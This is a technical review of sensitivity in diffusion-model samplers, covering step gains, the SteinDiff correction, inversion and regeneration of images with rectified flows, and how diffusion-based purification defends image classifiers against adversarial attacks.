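### Near 1 does not mean unstable

The result with 100 evaluations is much weaker evidence of a problem. Smaller steps change the state less, so the gain of each step approaches 1 regardless of how much the whole map amplifies or damps a difference. For Gaussian data with variance 0.01 in some direction, the exact flow from σ = 80 to σ = 0.002 shrinks a difference in that direction by a factor of about 800, but the geometric mean of the gain over 100 steps is 0.935. The largest single-step gain is even closer to 1. In a direction with variance 4, a DDIM step from σ = 0.1 to σ = 0.05 has a gain of 0.9988, even though every step contracts for Gaussian data with α = 1.

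Step gains slightly above 1 can compound into a large total gain if successive steps amplify the same direction. In the two-mode example with α = 1, no DDIM step with the exact denoiser can have a gain above about 4.5, but the flow below σ = 0.97 amplifies a difference at the boundary by 452. The largest step gain therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the gain of the whole map. Estimating that gain requires multiplying the step Jacobians along one run or differentiating the complete sampler.

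Li and Zeng illustrate the danger of losing contraction with the map that sends x to −x, which makes the state jump back and forth forever when applied repeatedly. A sampler, however, applies a different map at each noise level and then stops, rather than repeating one map to find a fixed point. The example also doesn't amplify errors, because the map preserves the distance between any two points.

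A sampler can also lose the certificate without being unstable on actual runs, because the certificate covers all inputs and a single sensitive point far from those runs can invalidate it. Poor images from very few steps can instead come from too much contraction, as with the two-step sampler for the two-mode data. Li and Zeng describe contraction as a sufficient condition, and their measurements show that practical steps can violate it, but not that violating it causes the poor images.

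### What SteinDiff corrects

Li and Zeng propose a correction called SteinDiff for sampling with few steps. Write T(x) for the state that the solver proposes. SteinDiff replaces it with

(1 − γ) x + γ T(x)

and chooses γ to minimise the expected squared distance to the clean image. Although the clean image is unknown, Stein's identity allows the sampler to estimate the best γ. The identity relates the average product of Gaussian noise with a function to the function's divergence, the sum of its derivatives along each coordinate. With u = x − T(x) and α = 1,

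γ = σ² · average(divergence of u) / average(|u|²)

The method estimates the divergence by multiplying the Jacobian of u by a random vector and taking the inner product of the result with the same vector.

If γ is treated as a constant, a direction with step gain μ under the solver now has gain 1 + γ(μ − 1). For γ between 0 and 1, this moves every gain towards 1. With γ = 0.5, a gain of 24 becomes 12.5 and a gain of 0.1 becomes 0.55. No positive γ can make an expanding direction (μ > 1) contract.

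The optimal γ may also lie above 1. For an exact denoiser and a DDIM step with α = 1 that multiplies the noise by q, u equals (1 − q)(x − D), where D is the denoiser's estimate. The error of D is uncorrelated with every function of x, so the minimisation gives γ = 1/(1 − q), which makes the corrected state equal to D. For a step that halves the noise, γ is 2.

This is the best estimate of the clean image, but the next step requires an image that still contains noise of level qσ. The correction also changes the gain from q + (1 − q)λ to λ, so expanding directions expand more and contracting directions contract more. Getting closer to the clean image in theory therefore does not necessarily make the sampler more stable or more accurate. The practical method uses estimates, a lower limit on γ and faster variants, so it may behave differently from this ideal case.

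SteinDiff improved FID in all the reported ImageNet comparisons at 64 by 64 pixels. The next table gives values for one of the two noise schedules, along with values for the unmodified solver given one more network evaluation (half a step).

| Solver | 3 steps | 3 steps with SteinDiff | 3.5 steps without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPM-Solver++ | 20.92 | 16.48 | 12.81 |
| UniPC | 27.70 | 19.92 | 17.04 |
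| Heun | 230.05 | 124.69 | 153.27 |

Adding one evaluation helped more than SteinDiff did for two of the three solvers here, and for all three under the other schedule. By the paper's count, SteinDiff uses no additional evaluations, but its divergence estimates require derivatives of the network, and the experiments used five random vectors for these estimates. SteinDiff's benefit shrinks as the number of steps rises. At 13 steps, it lowers the FID of DPM-Solver++ only from 1.83 to 1.76.

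On 256 by 256 bedroom images, a SteinDiff variant that also looks two steps ahead improved image quality, lowering the FID from 18.61 to 7.64 at 5 evaluations and from 3.17 to 2.77 at 20. Li and Zeng do not remeasure the step gains after the correction, so the results do not show that SteinDiff works by reducing sensitivity.

### Perturbing the starting noise of a complete sampler

*Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* measures the sensitivity of the whole sampling map, from starting noise to generated image. Its model has about 57.8 million parameters and generates 32 by 32 colour images like those in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A fixed-step Heun solver runs from pure noise at t = 0 to t = 0.999. The paper differentiates through the entire solver run and uses randomized singular value decomposition to find the directions in the starting noise that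 change the image most.

Moving the starting noise in random directions by about 0.55, or 1% of its typical length of 55, left images of an aeroplane and a car almost unchanged. Movements of the same length along the first three singular directions changed the shape of the aeroplane and the front or side of the car, but the images remained recognisable. Later singular directions had weaker effects.

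The paper interprets the random test as evidence that the flow contracts perturbations that point off the data manifold, but the visual result could also occur without contraction. A perturbation of length 0.55 spread over 3,072 values is about 0.01 per value. If the map had a gain of 1 in every direction, the image would change by the same amount per value, just over one brightness level out of 256, which would be practically invisible.

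The singular directions give clearer evidence, because a visible change in shape must be much larger. For example, if the root-mean-square change across the image is 0.1, the gain is 10. A random movement of the same length would barely show this gain, because its component along any one singular direction is only about 0.01.

The model also differs from an ordinary diffusion model in that its training pairs noise vectors with images to keep the total squared distance small, instead of pairing them at random. The learned map therefore approximates optimal transport instead of the exact sampling map of diffusion, and its singular directions may differ from those of a DDIM sampler trained on the same photographs.

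The accompanying theorem assumes exact optimal transport to data on a smooth lower-dimensional surface. From time t_0 to time t, differences perpendicular to the surface at the final image shrink by the factor (1 − t)/(1 − t_0), which tends to zero as t approaches 1. Differences along the surface tend to a finite, nonzero limit. The paper describes these as preserved, but they can still grow or shrink. Along a principal direction, they are multiplied by a factor that tends to 1/(t_0 + (1 − t_0)h), where h is a curvature of the function that defines the transport. With t_0 = h = 0.1, the limit is about 5.3.

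A further test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. It added random changes of length 2 to starting noise with a typical length of 28. All eight changed images shown were still valid digits. For changes made at t = 0, 24 directions accounted for 95% of the variance in the resulting output changes. That number rose to 181 for changes made at t = 0.75, because less of the flow remained to act on them.

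This result shows that the flow concentrates random changes into a few output directions, but not how much it amplifies or damps them. A map with 24 singular values of 50 and 760 singular values of 2 would produce about the same concentration, and it would expand every perturbation. Dividing all those values by 100 would leave the concentration unchanged, but the map would then contract every perturbation.

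## Inverting an image and regenerating it

To edit a real photograph with a diffusion model, people often invert the photograph to noise, then generate from that noise with a different prompt. If the prompt and network stay the same, generation should return the original photograph, but the result is sometimes visibly different, partly because the sampling map amplifies errors in the recovered noise.

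### Why the round trip should be exact

Most recent work on inversion uses rectified flows, the kind of model behind the text-to-image systems Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. These models mix image and noise as

x_t = (1 − t) · image + t · noise

so t = 0 is the image and t = 1 is pure noise. The network estimates the velocity u(x, t), the average of noise minus image over all the pairs that could have produced x. The sampling equation dx/dt = u(x, t) is the probability flow ODE for this schedule. If u is smooth, exactly one solution passes through each state, so the path from an image up to its noise also leads back down to the same image. Duan, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *SlerpFlow*, therefore describe reconstruction as lossless in principle, provided that the integration is precise.

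Finite steps break this symmetry. A generation step of size h goes from x_j to

x_{j−1} = x_j − h u(x_j, t_j)

Undoing a sampling step exactly requires the velocity at x_j, the state that inversion is trying to find. Kim, Yoon and Hong (2026) explain in *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness* that the simplest method instead uses the velocity at the known state x_{j−1}. An inversion step followed by a sampling step then misses the starting point by the step size h times the difference between the two velocities. That difference is roughly proportional to h, so each step contributes an error of order h² and the whole round trip an error of order h.

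For Gaussian data, each step multiplies each component of the state by a known factor. Inverting an image with 50 Euler steps and regenerating it with another 50 preserves 94% of its component in a direction with variance 4, and 84% in a direction with variance 0.01. With 500 steps each way, it preserves 99.4% and 98.2%. The loss is greater in the low-variance direction even though generation shrinks errors tenfold there, so a round trip can lose fine detail without amplifying errors.

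An error e in the recovered noise changes the regenerated image by about Je, where J is the Jacobian of the sampling map, but e and J are not independent. If inversion makes an error at level t, the rest of the inversion carries it up to the noise and regeneration carries it back down. To first order, the two passes above t cancel, so the error reaches the image multiplied only by the Jacobian of the flow from t down to the image. In the two-mode example, an error on the boundary path grows by a factor of 452 if it arises at σ = 0.97, but only by 2.8 if it arises at σ = 0.1. Inversion errors made near σ = 0.97 are the most damaging on this path because regeneration carries them through the whole range where the paths to the two modes separate.

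### The instability coefficient and reconstruction error

*Instability in Diffusion ODEs* attributes large reconstruction errors to this amplification. It defines the instability coefficient of a map at a point x in a direction u as |Ju|/|u|, where J is the map's Jacobian at x. This is the gain for an infinitesimal change in that direction. The paper calls the map intrinsically unstable at x if the coefficient exceeds 1 in at least one direction. This condition is weak, since the sampling map for Gaussian data meets it at every point if the data's variance exceeds 1 in even one direction.

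The paper also defines a coefficient for finite perturbations and proves that some finite perturbation has a coefficient arbitrarily close to the infinitesimal value. Other finite perturbations may have much smaller coefficients, as they do at the boundary in the two-mode example.

A first experiment used a mixture of three Gaussians in the plane. The researchers generated outputs from a 201 by 201 grid of starting points between −1 and 1, then divided the distance between the outputs of vertical neighbours by the grid spacing of 0.01. This ratio was well above 1 in a central region. Along a line through that region, larger perturbations also grew, both horizontally and vertically.

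A second experiment in the plane compared the coefficient with the reconstruction error. It drew points uniformly from a square, inverted and regenerated each one, and recorded the root-mean-square difference. To estimate the coefficient, it then added a small random perturbation to the recovered noise, regenerated again and divided the change in the output by the size of the perturbation. Points with larger coefficients had larger reconstruction errors. Uniform sampling makes such points common because it includes many places where the mixture has little probability.

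The researchers repeated this procedure on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 100 randomly chosen photographs from the COCO 2014 validation set, using the Euler method with 500 steps for inversion and 500 for regeneration. They reported a significant positive correlation between the coefficient and the error, but did not give its value in the text. The relation was also positive when they used the second-order Heun method on the same photographs with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX, so it is not specific to the Euler method.

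The correlation is consistent with the proposed explanation but does not rule out others. The experiments did not measure the error in the recovered noise, so we cannot tell how much of the reconstruction error comes from a large error in the noise and how much from a large gain. The coefficient also came from random perturbations, which rarely point in the same direction as the solver's error.

Ordinary differences between images could also contribute. In the Gaussian calculation with 50 steps, a component of one standard deviation loses 0.115 in the direction with gain 2 and 0.016 in the direction with gain 0.1. Gain and absolute error rise together in this case simply because the data vary more in one direction than in the other. A sharper test would compare the recovered noise with the noise from an inversion using many more steps, then check whether the difference multiplied by the gain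 predicts the reconstruction error.

One theorem in the paper combines the two effects. If the coefficient exceeds C along the whole segment between the true and the recovered noise, an upper bound on the reconstruction error is at least

h M₂ · C(C − 1) / (2 log C)

where M₂ bounds the second derivative of the path. For C = 10 this is about 20 h M₂. A large upper bound does not imply a large error, however. The derivation lets the inversion error grow as fast as a Lipschitz constant allows and then multiplies it by C, although exact inversion shrinks errors in the directions that generation expands.

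### The theorem for high dimensions

The paper's main theoretical claim is that instability becomes almost certain as the number of dimensions n grows. It uses the geometric mean of the singular values, which by the volume identity equals the n-th root of the noise density at z divided by the model's density at the image x = G(z), where G is the exact sampling map. Let P_M be the probability that this mean exceeds a threshold M when x is a random real image. The first step is the bound

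P_M ≥ 1 − ε − δ

Here δ is the probability that the squared length of the image's exact inverted noise exceeds 2n + 3√(2n). Typical Gaussian noise has a squared length of about n, or a root-mean-square value of about 1. For n = 3,072, the limit allows a root-mean-square value of up to 1.44. ε is the probability that the model's density at x is too high for the argument to work, which for M = 1 and n = 3,072 means above roughly 0.14ⁿ. If neither event occurs, the noise density exceeds the model's density by a factor of more than Mⁿ, and the geometric mean exceeds M.

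The second step is to prove that ε and δ both tend to zero. The paper assumes the following.

- Real images fill the whole cube [0, 1]ⁿ of possible pixel values.
- Their density is continuous and nowhere in the cube falls below a constant C₀ > 0.
- The model's distribution is a mixture of m neighbourhoods, one for each training image, with Gaussian blur around each.
- The number m stays constant as n grows.
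- The neighbourhoods do not overlap, and a minimum distance separates them.
- Each neighbourhood fits in a small cube with sides much shorter than 1.
- At least a fixed share of each blurred neighbourhood's probability stays inside the neighbourhood.

The last two assumptions imply that the blur shrinks as n grows, because a blurred image has to stay inside the small cube in every coordinate. The neighbourhoods and their surroundings then occupy a vanishing fraction of the large cube. The model's density is extremely low everywhere else.

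The second assumption requires a density of at least C₀ everywhere in the cube. If C₀ does not depend on n, this oddly implies that a fixed share C₀ of the "real" images have independent, uniformly random pixel values. With C₀ = 0.01, one image in a hundred looks like television static. Such images lie far from every training image, so they alone can supply unstable points.

To bring ε to zero, the proof also relies on an unlisted assumption that the ratio between the largest and smallest densities of real images near the training examples stays bounded as n grows. Real images could then be only a constant factor more common than static near the training set, and since these neighbourhoods have almost no volume, almost no real image would lie in them. This is implausible for photographs. If each of 3,072 pixel values were effectively confined to half its range, the density of real images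 would already be 2³⁰⁷² times that of uniform static.

Holding m constant matters less, because even a billion neighbourhoods with sides of 0.1 would fill only about 10⁻³⁰⁶³ of the cube. The assumption that the model generates only near its training images matters more. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan's networks do not fit this assumption, since they produced similar faces after training on separate sets of photographs.

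The proof's arguments for δ and ε contradict each other. The argument for δ assumes that the distribution of real images remains absolutely continuous with respect to the model's distribution in the infinite-dimensional limit, so events that become improbable for generated images must also become improbable for real ones. But ε tends to zero only if nearly all real images lie where the model's density is below the threshold, and generated images almost never lie there.

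A small example shows how the conclusion can fail. Suppose the training set contains two uniformly grey images with pixel values 0.1 and 0.3, and the model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each. Let the real images be pure static, which satisfies both assumptions about real images with C₀ = 1. The model's density at a typical static image is tiny, but inverting the image gives noise with a root-mean-square value of about 35, where the noise density is even lower. Near that point the sampling map shrinks every change to about 1% of its size, so the image is stable. The example extends to larger n if the added noise shrinks slowly.

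The theorem concerns images from a distribution other than the model's, so it does not imply that typical samples of the model sit at unstable points. If the model's samples are confined to a few neighbourhoods with sides of 0.1, the entropy identity implies that the geometric mean of the sampling map's singular values, averaged logarithmically over samples, is at most about 0.024, although some directions may still expand. The bound P_M ≥ 1 − ε − δ does not depend on the disputed steps. An individual photograph is at an unstable point if the model gives it a sufficiently low density and its inverted noise has an ordinary length.

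### Better inversion for rectified flows

In 2026 several groups reduced reconstruction errors on PIE-Bench, a set of 700 images for testing edits. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 20 dB when the root-mean-square pixel error is 10% of the full range and 30 dB when it is about 3%.

*Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (Wang, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) builds on the instability theorem. Its method, Proximal-Mean Inversion, keeps a running average of the velocities during inversion and moves each step's velocity a fixed distance, mainly towards this average, without extra network evaluations. On FLUX with prompts, the method raised PSNR by 0.46 dB for Euler, 1.22 dB for Heun, 1.55 dB for RF-Solver and 0.70 dB for FireFlow, which reuses the previous step's velocity to obtain second-order accuracy. Without prompts, the gains were between 0.86 and 2.10 dB.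 On Stable Diffusion 3.5 with FireFlow, the gain was 0.01 dB.

These runs also fed some of the network's internal features from inversion into the regeneration. These features carried extra information about the photograph, so the PSNR does not measure how well it can be recovered from the inverted noise alone. The correction is also only loosely connected to the theorem. Wang and colleagues derive its size from the limit on the length of the inverted noise, but they require the noise to be longer than the limit, while the instability argument applies only when it is shorter. They do not measure the instability coefficient, so the improvement could come entirely from smaller errors in the noise.

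Kim and colleagues keep the generation step fixed and solve it for the unknown earlier state. They start from a guess x and repeatedly replace it with

x_{j−1} + h u(x, t_j)

If the guesses converge, they give the exact inverse of the discrete step, however coarse the step is. Convergence is guaranteed when the step size h times the Lipschitz constant of the velocity is below 1, so it is harder to guarantee with large steps or sensitive networks.

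When the researchers ran the iteration on the same image from different random guesses, the remaining mismatch became small, but the distance between the results stayed about ten times larger than the mismatch. They interpret these results as distinct approximate solutions, but stress that the ideal continuous flow may still be invertible. A strongly contracting generation step could produce the same pattern even if there were only one exact solution. If a step sends two states ten units apart to within one unit of the same target, the outputs are at most two units apart, so the step's gain between those states is at most 0.2.

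SelFix guides the iteration towards the solution whose velocity is closest to the previous step's, because straighter inversion paths gave better reconstructions. This guidance fades as the iteration proceeds, so it does not change the equation being solved. With about 165 network evaluations, SelFix reached 28.29 dB, compared with 26.98 dB for FireFlow, 19.54 dB for plain reverse integration and 15.05 dB for the unguided iteration.

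The result depends on more than straightness, since a constant strong pull gave straighter paths but only 15.53 dB. SelFix also averages successive guesses to damp oscillations. It reached only 16.77 dB without this averaging, but 23.69 dB with the averaging and a random target in place of the straight continuation, so much of the benefit comes from getting the iteration to converge.

Duan and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that curvature keeps the state close to the data manifold. They argue that a straight Euler step pushes the state outwards by adding h² times the squared sideways velocity to its squared length. Their method, SlerpFlow, updates the state's length and direction separately and turns the direction along an arc. It gained 0.54 dB over FireFlow without prompts and 0.80 dB with them. The extra length is a real Euler error, but a straight line between an image and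 a noise vector stays in the region of probable noisy states, because training creates its noisy states on such lines.

| Method | FireFlow's PSNR in the same paper | PSNR with the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal-Mean Inversion added to FireFlow (Wang and colleagues) | 29.72 | 30.42 | 0.70 |
| SelFix (Kim and colleagues) | 26.98 | 28.29 | 1.31 |
| SlerpFlow, with prompts (Duan and colleagues) | 20.39 | 21.19 | 0.80 |

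FireFlow's score varies by more than 9 dB between the papers. Differences in settings therefore affect the score more than differences between methods do, so the gains cannot be added or ranked. Each gain means that the typical pixel error falls by roughly 8% to 14%.

Gains in reconstruction also carry over only partly to editing. SelFix beat RF-Solver by about 7 dB in reconstruction, but by only 0.14 dB in preserving the background when the prompt changed. A new prompt changes the sampling map, so an accurate inverse of the old map no longer guarantees that the rest of the image stays the same.

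### What an exactly reversible solver leaves unchanged

Some samplers avoid the round-trip error by design. A simple example is the leapfrog scheme, which stores two neighbouring states and computes

x_{j+1} = x_{j−1} + 2h u(x_j, t_j)

The same equation gives x_{j−1} from x_j and x_{j+1}, using the same network evaluation. Inverting an image and then regenerating it therefore returns the original, apart from rounding error, even if the steps are coarse and the network is poor.

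This exactness gives no information about the Jacobian J. If a user changes the recovered noise z by e, the new image differs from the original by about Je, as with any other sampler that has the same map. In the two-mode example, an image at 0 inverts to a starting value of 0 and returns exactly, but changing the starting value by 0.001 moves the output to about 0.21. Editing the noise, mixing it with another image's noise or storing it at low precision all introduce such changes.

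Making a solver reversible can add sensitivity that the ODE itself lacks. The earlier example dx/dt = −3x, run for one unit of time, shrinks every difference to about 5% of its size. Fifty leapfrog steps reproduce this shrinking solution but also introduce a spurious one that alternates in sign and grows about twentyfold. Changing only one of the two stored states produces a mix of both solutions, and the final state moves by about ten times the change. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* cites an earlier observation of similar behaviour in image models, where reversible samplers with auxiliary variables turned small perturbations of the inverted noise into large changes in the reconstruction.

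## Purifying attacked images with diffusion models

Inverting an attacked image exactly and then regenerating it exactly preserves the attacker's change. Removing that change requires discarding some information about the image, which purification does by adding noise before denoising. How well this protects a classifier depends on how strongly the procedure contracts the attacker's change and whether the attacker can predict the noise.

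### The 2022 claim

An adversarial attack is a small change to an image that people hardly notice but that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a defence called DiffPure, which works with existing classifiers. It adds noise to the image up to a chosen level, runs a stochastic sampler back to zero noise and passes the result to the classifier. The noise level has to be high enough to remove the attack but low enough to preserve the object in the picture.

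For CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses only the first tenth of the noise schedule. With pixel values between −1 and 1, this gives α ≈ 0.95 and σ ≈ 0.32, so the noise on a typical pixel is about five times the largest change the tested attacks are allowed to make. Nie and colleagues observed that the purified images "match the clean images" and supported the method with two theorems.

One theorem shows that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence compares whole collections of images, not individual ones. If an attack turned every cat into a convincing dog and every dog into a convincing cat, the two distributions could be identical even though every label would be wrong.

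The other theorem bounds the distance between the purified and the clean image by the length of the attack plus two terms that grow with the noise. This bound is never smaller than the attack's length, so it cannot show that purification brings an image closer to its clean version. For CIFAR-10, the attack is at most 3.5 long on this pixel scale, while one of the additional terms alone exceeds 26.

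DiffPure's robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, looked strong in experiments. On CIFAR-10, when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, DiffPure reached 70.64%. The best comparable result from adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, was 65.24%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels and a ResNet-50 classifier, the figures were 40.93% and 37.89%.

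Replacing the stochastic sampler with the probability flow ODE reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 39.86% but slightly raised accuracy on clean images. Nie and colleagues suggested that deterministic sampling was easier to attack because it introduced less randomness.

### Stronger attacks lower the figures

Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves the image slightly in the direction that increases the loss, then brings the total change back within a set limit if it has gone over. With a purifier in front of the classifier, the gradient has to pass through every denoising step, which can take more memory than a computer has. The gradient also changes with every noise draw, so attackers often average it over several draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

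Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation. Lee and Kim (*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, 2023) instead backpropagated directly through the sampler, or through a version with fewer steps if memory ran out. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients but 46.84% with direct ones. Under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks used for the original figure, it was 63.60% even with direct gradients. Much of DiffPure's apparent advantage therefore came from weak attacks. An adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture had a robust accuracy of 66.01% under PGD.

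Other groups obtained similar values. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports 46.88%, and *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% with the DDPM sampler and 41.21% with the deterministic DDIM sampler, both with 100 denoising steps. Lee and Kim also found DDIM weaker at this noise level, with 37.15% against 44.77% for DDPM. With twice as many noising steps, however, DDIM scored higher, with 51.29% against 50.43%.

### Purified images end farther from the originals

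Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested the claim about clean images. They attacked CIFAR-10 images and measured the distance to the clean originals before and after purification, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Purifier | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM: noising, then stochastic denoising | 1.077 | 3.641 |
| Reverse-only: stochastic denoising without noising | 1.149 | 3.078 |
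| DDIM: noising, then deterministic denoising | 1.080 | 2.810 |

All three moved the images farther from the originals. The structural similarity index, a perceptual measure, also fell, from 0.964 to 0.869 for DDIM. On ImageNet, the distance to the originals grew from about 3.5 to 17.7.

This result refutes the literal claim that purification restores the clean image, but it has little to do with attacks, because random noise of length 1.004 produced almost the same final distance under DDPM, 3.598. Adding noise at this level moves an image by about 9 and destroys fine detail, so the sampler has to replace that detail with something plausible, even if the diffusion model is perfect.

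The effect is easy to calculate for Gaussian data. Let r be the combined gain of noising and exact deterministic denoising in a direction with variance c. For clean inputs, the average squared distance between purified and original images in that direction is 2c(1 − r) for the exact deterministic sampler and 2c(1 − r²) for the exact stochastic sampler. The stochastic sampler's output should therefore be between 1 and 1.41 times as far from the original as the deterministic sampler's. The measured ratio of DDPM's distance to DDIM's is 1.30.

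Purification brings an image closer to the original only if the perturbation is larger than the detail that the sampler has to replace. In the same experiments, purification reduced the distance between an image with random noise and the original from 16.05 to 9.31.

Liu and Wei also tested whether purification works because it makes attacked images, as a group, more like clean ones, as measured by FID. When the reverse-only method went from 20 steps to 150, FID rose from 0.150 to 0.201, meaning the purified images matched the clean ones less closely. (These values are small because FID was calculated with a reduced set of image features.) Yet robust accuracy against an attacker who knew the random draws rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

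### Fixed and varying randomness

To separate the effect of the input from that of the noise draw, Liu and Wei purified many slightly perturbed versions of an image with the DDPM sampler. The perturbed inputs were an average distance of 1.004 from their centre. With the randomness fixed, the outputs were an average of 0.241 from their own centre, so the purifier shrank a typical random change to about a quarter of its size.

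With fresh randomness, the outputs lay 3.282 from their centre. They spread almost as widely, to about 3.28, when every run started from the same image, so this growth is not amplification of the input change. The noise draw contributed about 170 times as much variance as the perturbation.

An attacker who computes a gradient with one draw therefore attacks a different function from the one the defender will use. Liu and Wei removed this mismatch by fixing the random seeds for both the attack and the test. The DDPM purifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell from 71.9% to 23.7%, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at about 86%.

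The 71.9% comes from PGD without EOT. Averaging gradients over 15 draws reduced it to 59.3%, and other groups got even lower values with more PGD steps. The drop from 71.9% therefore overstates how much unpredictable noise helps against a capable attacker.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) independently ran the same kind of test in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, letting the attacker know the random draws of the noising, the denoising or both. DDIM lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the noising draw, its only source of randomness. DDPM kept a substantial part of its robustness until the attacker also knew the denoising draws. Liu and Wei cite a robust accuracy of 16.8% from that work with the randomness controlled, somewhat below their own 23.7%.

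On ImageNet, Liu and Wei measured a fall from 63.7% to 29.5%. Computing full gradients was not feasible for them there, so they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the purifier normally but treats it as the identity function when calculating the gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation is poor because a diffusion purifier makes larger, structured changes even to a clean image, whereas blurring and compression leave an image nearly unchanged. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim found that DiffPure scored 81.45% under BPDA but 46.84% under their stronger attack. A full-gradient attack would probably lower the ImageNet figure with fixed randomness below 29.5%.

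### How the score produces the contraction

Consider one DDPM step from level t to the next lower level r, and let q = α_t/α_r, a number slightly below 1. With fixed randomness, a small change along an eigenvector of the score Jacobian with eigenvalue h has gain

(1 + (1 − q²) h) / q

For a random change in d dimensions and a small step, the gain is approximately

(1 + (1 − q²) · (Σh)/d) / q

where Σh, the sum of the eigenvalues, is the divergence of the score. A negative divergence means that the score vectors around a point converge and carry nearby states towards each other. Liu and Wei identify this convergence as the source of the contraction. The threshold of −1/2 for stochastic sampling applies here to the average eigenvalue, which has to lie below it before the step contracts a random change.

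Off-manifold directions easily meet this condition. At σ = 0.32, a direction in which the data hardly vary has an eigenvalue of about −1/σ², or −10. In directions where the data vary widely, the eigenvalue is much closer to zero and the change survives. The noising contributes little, because it only multiplies every change by α, about 0.95. (Liu and Wei put this factor at about 0.90, which is α².)

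For Gaussian data and fixed randomness, the complete purifier multiplies a perturbation by r with exact deterministic denoising and by r² with exact stochastic denoising. At this noise level, a perturbation in a direction where the data has variance 0.01 shrinks to 28% of its size under the deterministic sampler and 8% under the stochastic one. In a direction with variance 4, both samplers preserve at least 97% of the perturbation.

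Liu and Wei saw the same pattern when they followed a random perturbation through a trained model. It shrank quickly at first, then more and more slowly, as the off-manifold part disappeared and mostly on-manifold changes remained. The overall gain therefore depends heavily on how many directions the model preserves. If a purifier preserved k directions perfectly and erased the rest, its typical gain would be √(k/d), so DDIM's measured gain of 0.281 on CIFAR-10 would correspond to about 243 preserved directions out of 3,072. Real gains vary more gradually across directions, but many directions may still hardly contract even when the average gain is small.

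Near a boundary between two kinds of image, the score Jacobian can have large positive eigenvalues, as in the two-mode example, so the score does not converge everywhere. Liu and Wei describe convergence as typical of most of image space, and report that the measured contraction differs from the Gaussian prediction near the data.

### From the compression rate to robust accuracy

Liu and Wei call the average gain for small random changes the compression rate. For three purifiers at five noise levels, they measured this rate and the robust accuracy under PGD with fixed randomness. Each cell gives the compression rate followed by the robust accuracy.

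| Purifier | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.552; 0.1% | 0.420; 1.0% | 0.299; 8.6% | 0.231; 23.7% | 0.201; 35.3% |
| Reverse-only | 0.461; 0.6% | 0.355; 3.5% | 0.248; 18.5% | 0.195; 34.9% | 0.177; 43.0% |
| DDIM | 0.641; 0.1% | 0.499; 0.4% | 0.364; 2.2% | 0.281; 10.9% | 0.241; 15.6% |

At every noise level, DDIM contracted least and had the lowest, or tied for the lowest, robust accuracy. Purifiers with similar contraction rates had similar accuracy, even if they used different samplers. For example, DDPM with 150 steps had a rate of 0.201 and an accuracy of 35.3%, while the reverse-only method with 100 steps had a rate of 0.195 and an accuracy of 34.9%. Accuracy stayed below 9% until the rate fell under 0.3, then rose steeply.

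The classifier's margins explain the shape of this curve. An image's margin is the size of the smallest attack that changes the classifier's answer without a purifier, and Liu and Wei searched for this attack for each image. If the purifier shrinks changes to 0.231 of their size, an attack of 8 brightness levels should affect the classifier like an attack of about 1.85 levels. The predicted robust accuracy is the share of images whose margin is larger than that. Most margins fall within a narrow range, so a modest change in how much the purifier shrinks attacks can protect or expose many images.

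The margins have to be computed from the purified clean images, because those are the classifier's inputs. With these margins, the predictions for 100 steps were close to the measurements.

| Purifier | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse-only | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Liu and Wei published compression rates and predictions for ImageNet but no matching measurements. VPSDE is a continuous-time stochastic sampler, and DPM-20 is a fast deterministic solver.

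| Purifier | Accuracy on clean images | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 73.6% | 0.147 | 42.2% |
| VPSDE | 75.4% | 0.165 | 38.0% |
| DPM-20 | 59.8% | 0.337 | 0.5% |

The prediction for DDPM looks too high, because the BPDA attack with fixed randomness had already reduced robust accuracy on ImageNet to 29.5%, and a stronger attack could only reduce it further. The two runs differ in clean accuracy (73.6% and 68.5%), so their settings may differ too. If the settings match, the prediction is at least 12.7 points too high, and the relation found on CIFAR-10 does not hold unchanged on ImageNet.

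### Why an average can predict an attack

The compression rate is an average over random directions, but an attacker chooses the direction. Let J be the Jacobian of the purifier with fixed randomness, and w the gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified image. By the chain rule, the gradient at the input is Jᵀw, so a small attack of length δ can raise the loss by about δ|Jᵀw|.

If w has no particular relation to the directions that the purifier preserves, |Jᵀw| is typically close to the compression rate times |w|. The average gain then also describes the best attack. If w points mainly along preserved directions, the same compression rate gives much less protection. The close predictions on CIFAR-10 suggest that this classifier's sensitive directions were not strongly concentrated among the preserved ones. (The tested attacks limit each pixel separately instead of the total length,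 which changes the exact formula but not this dependence.)

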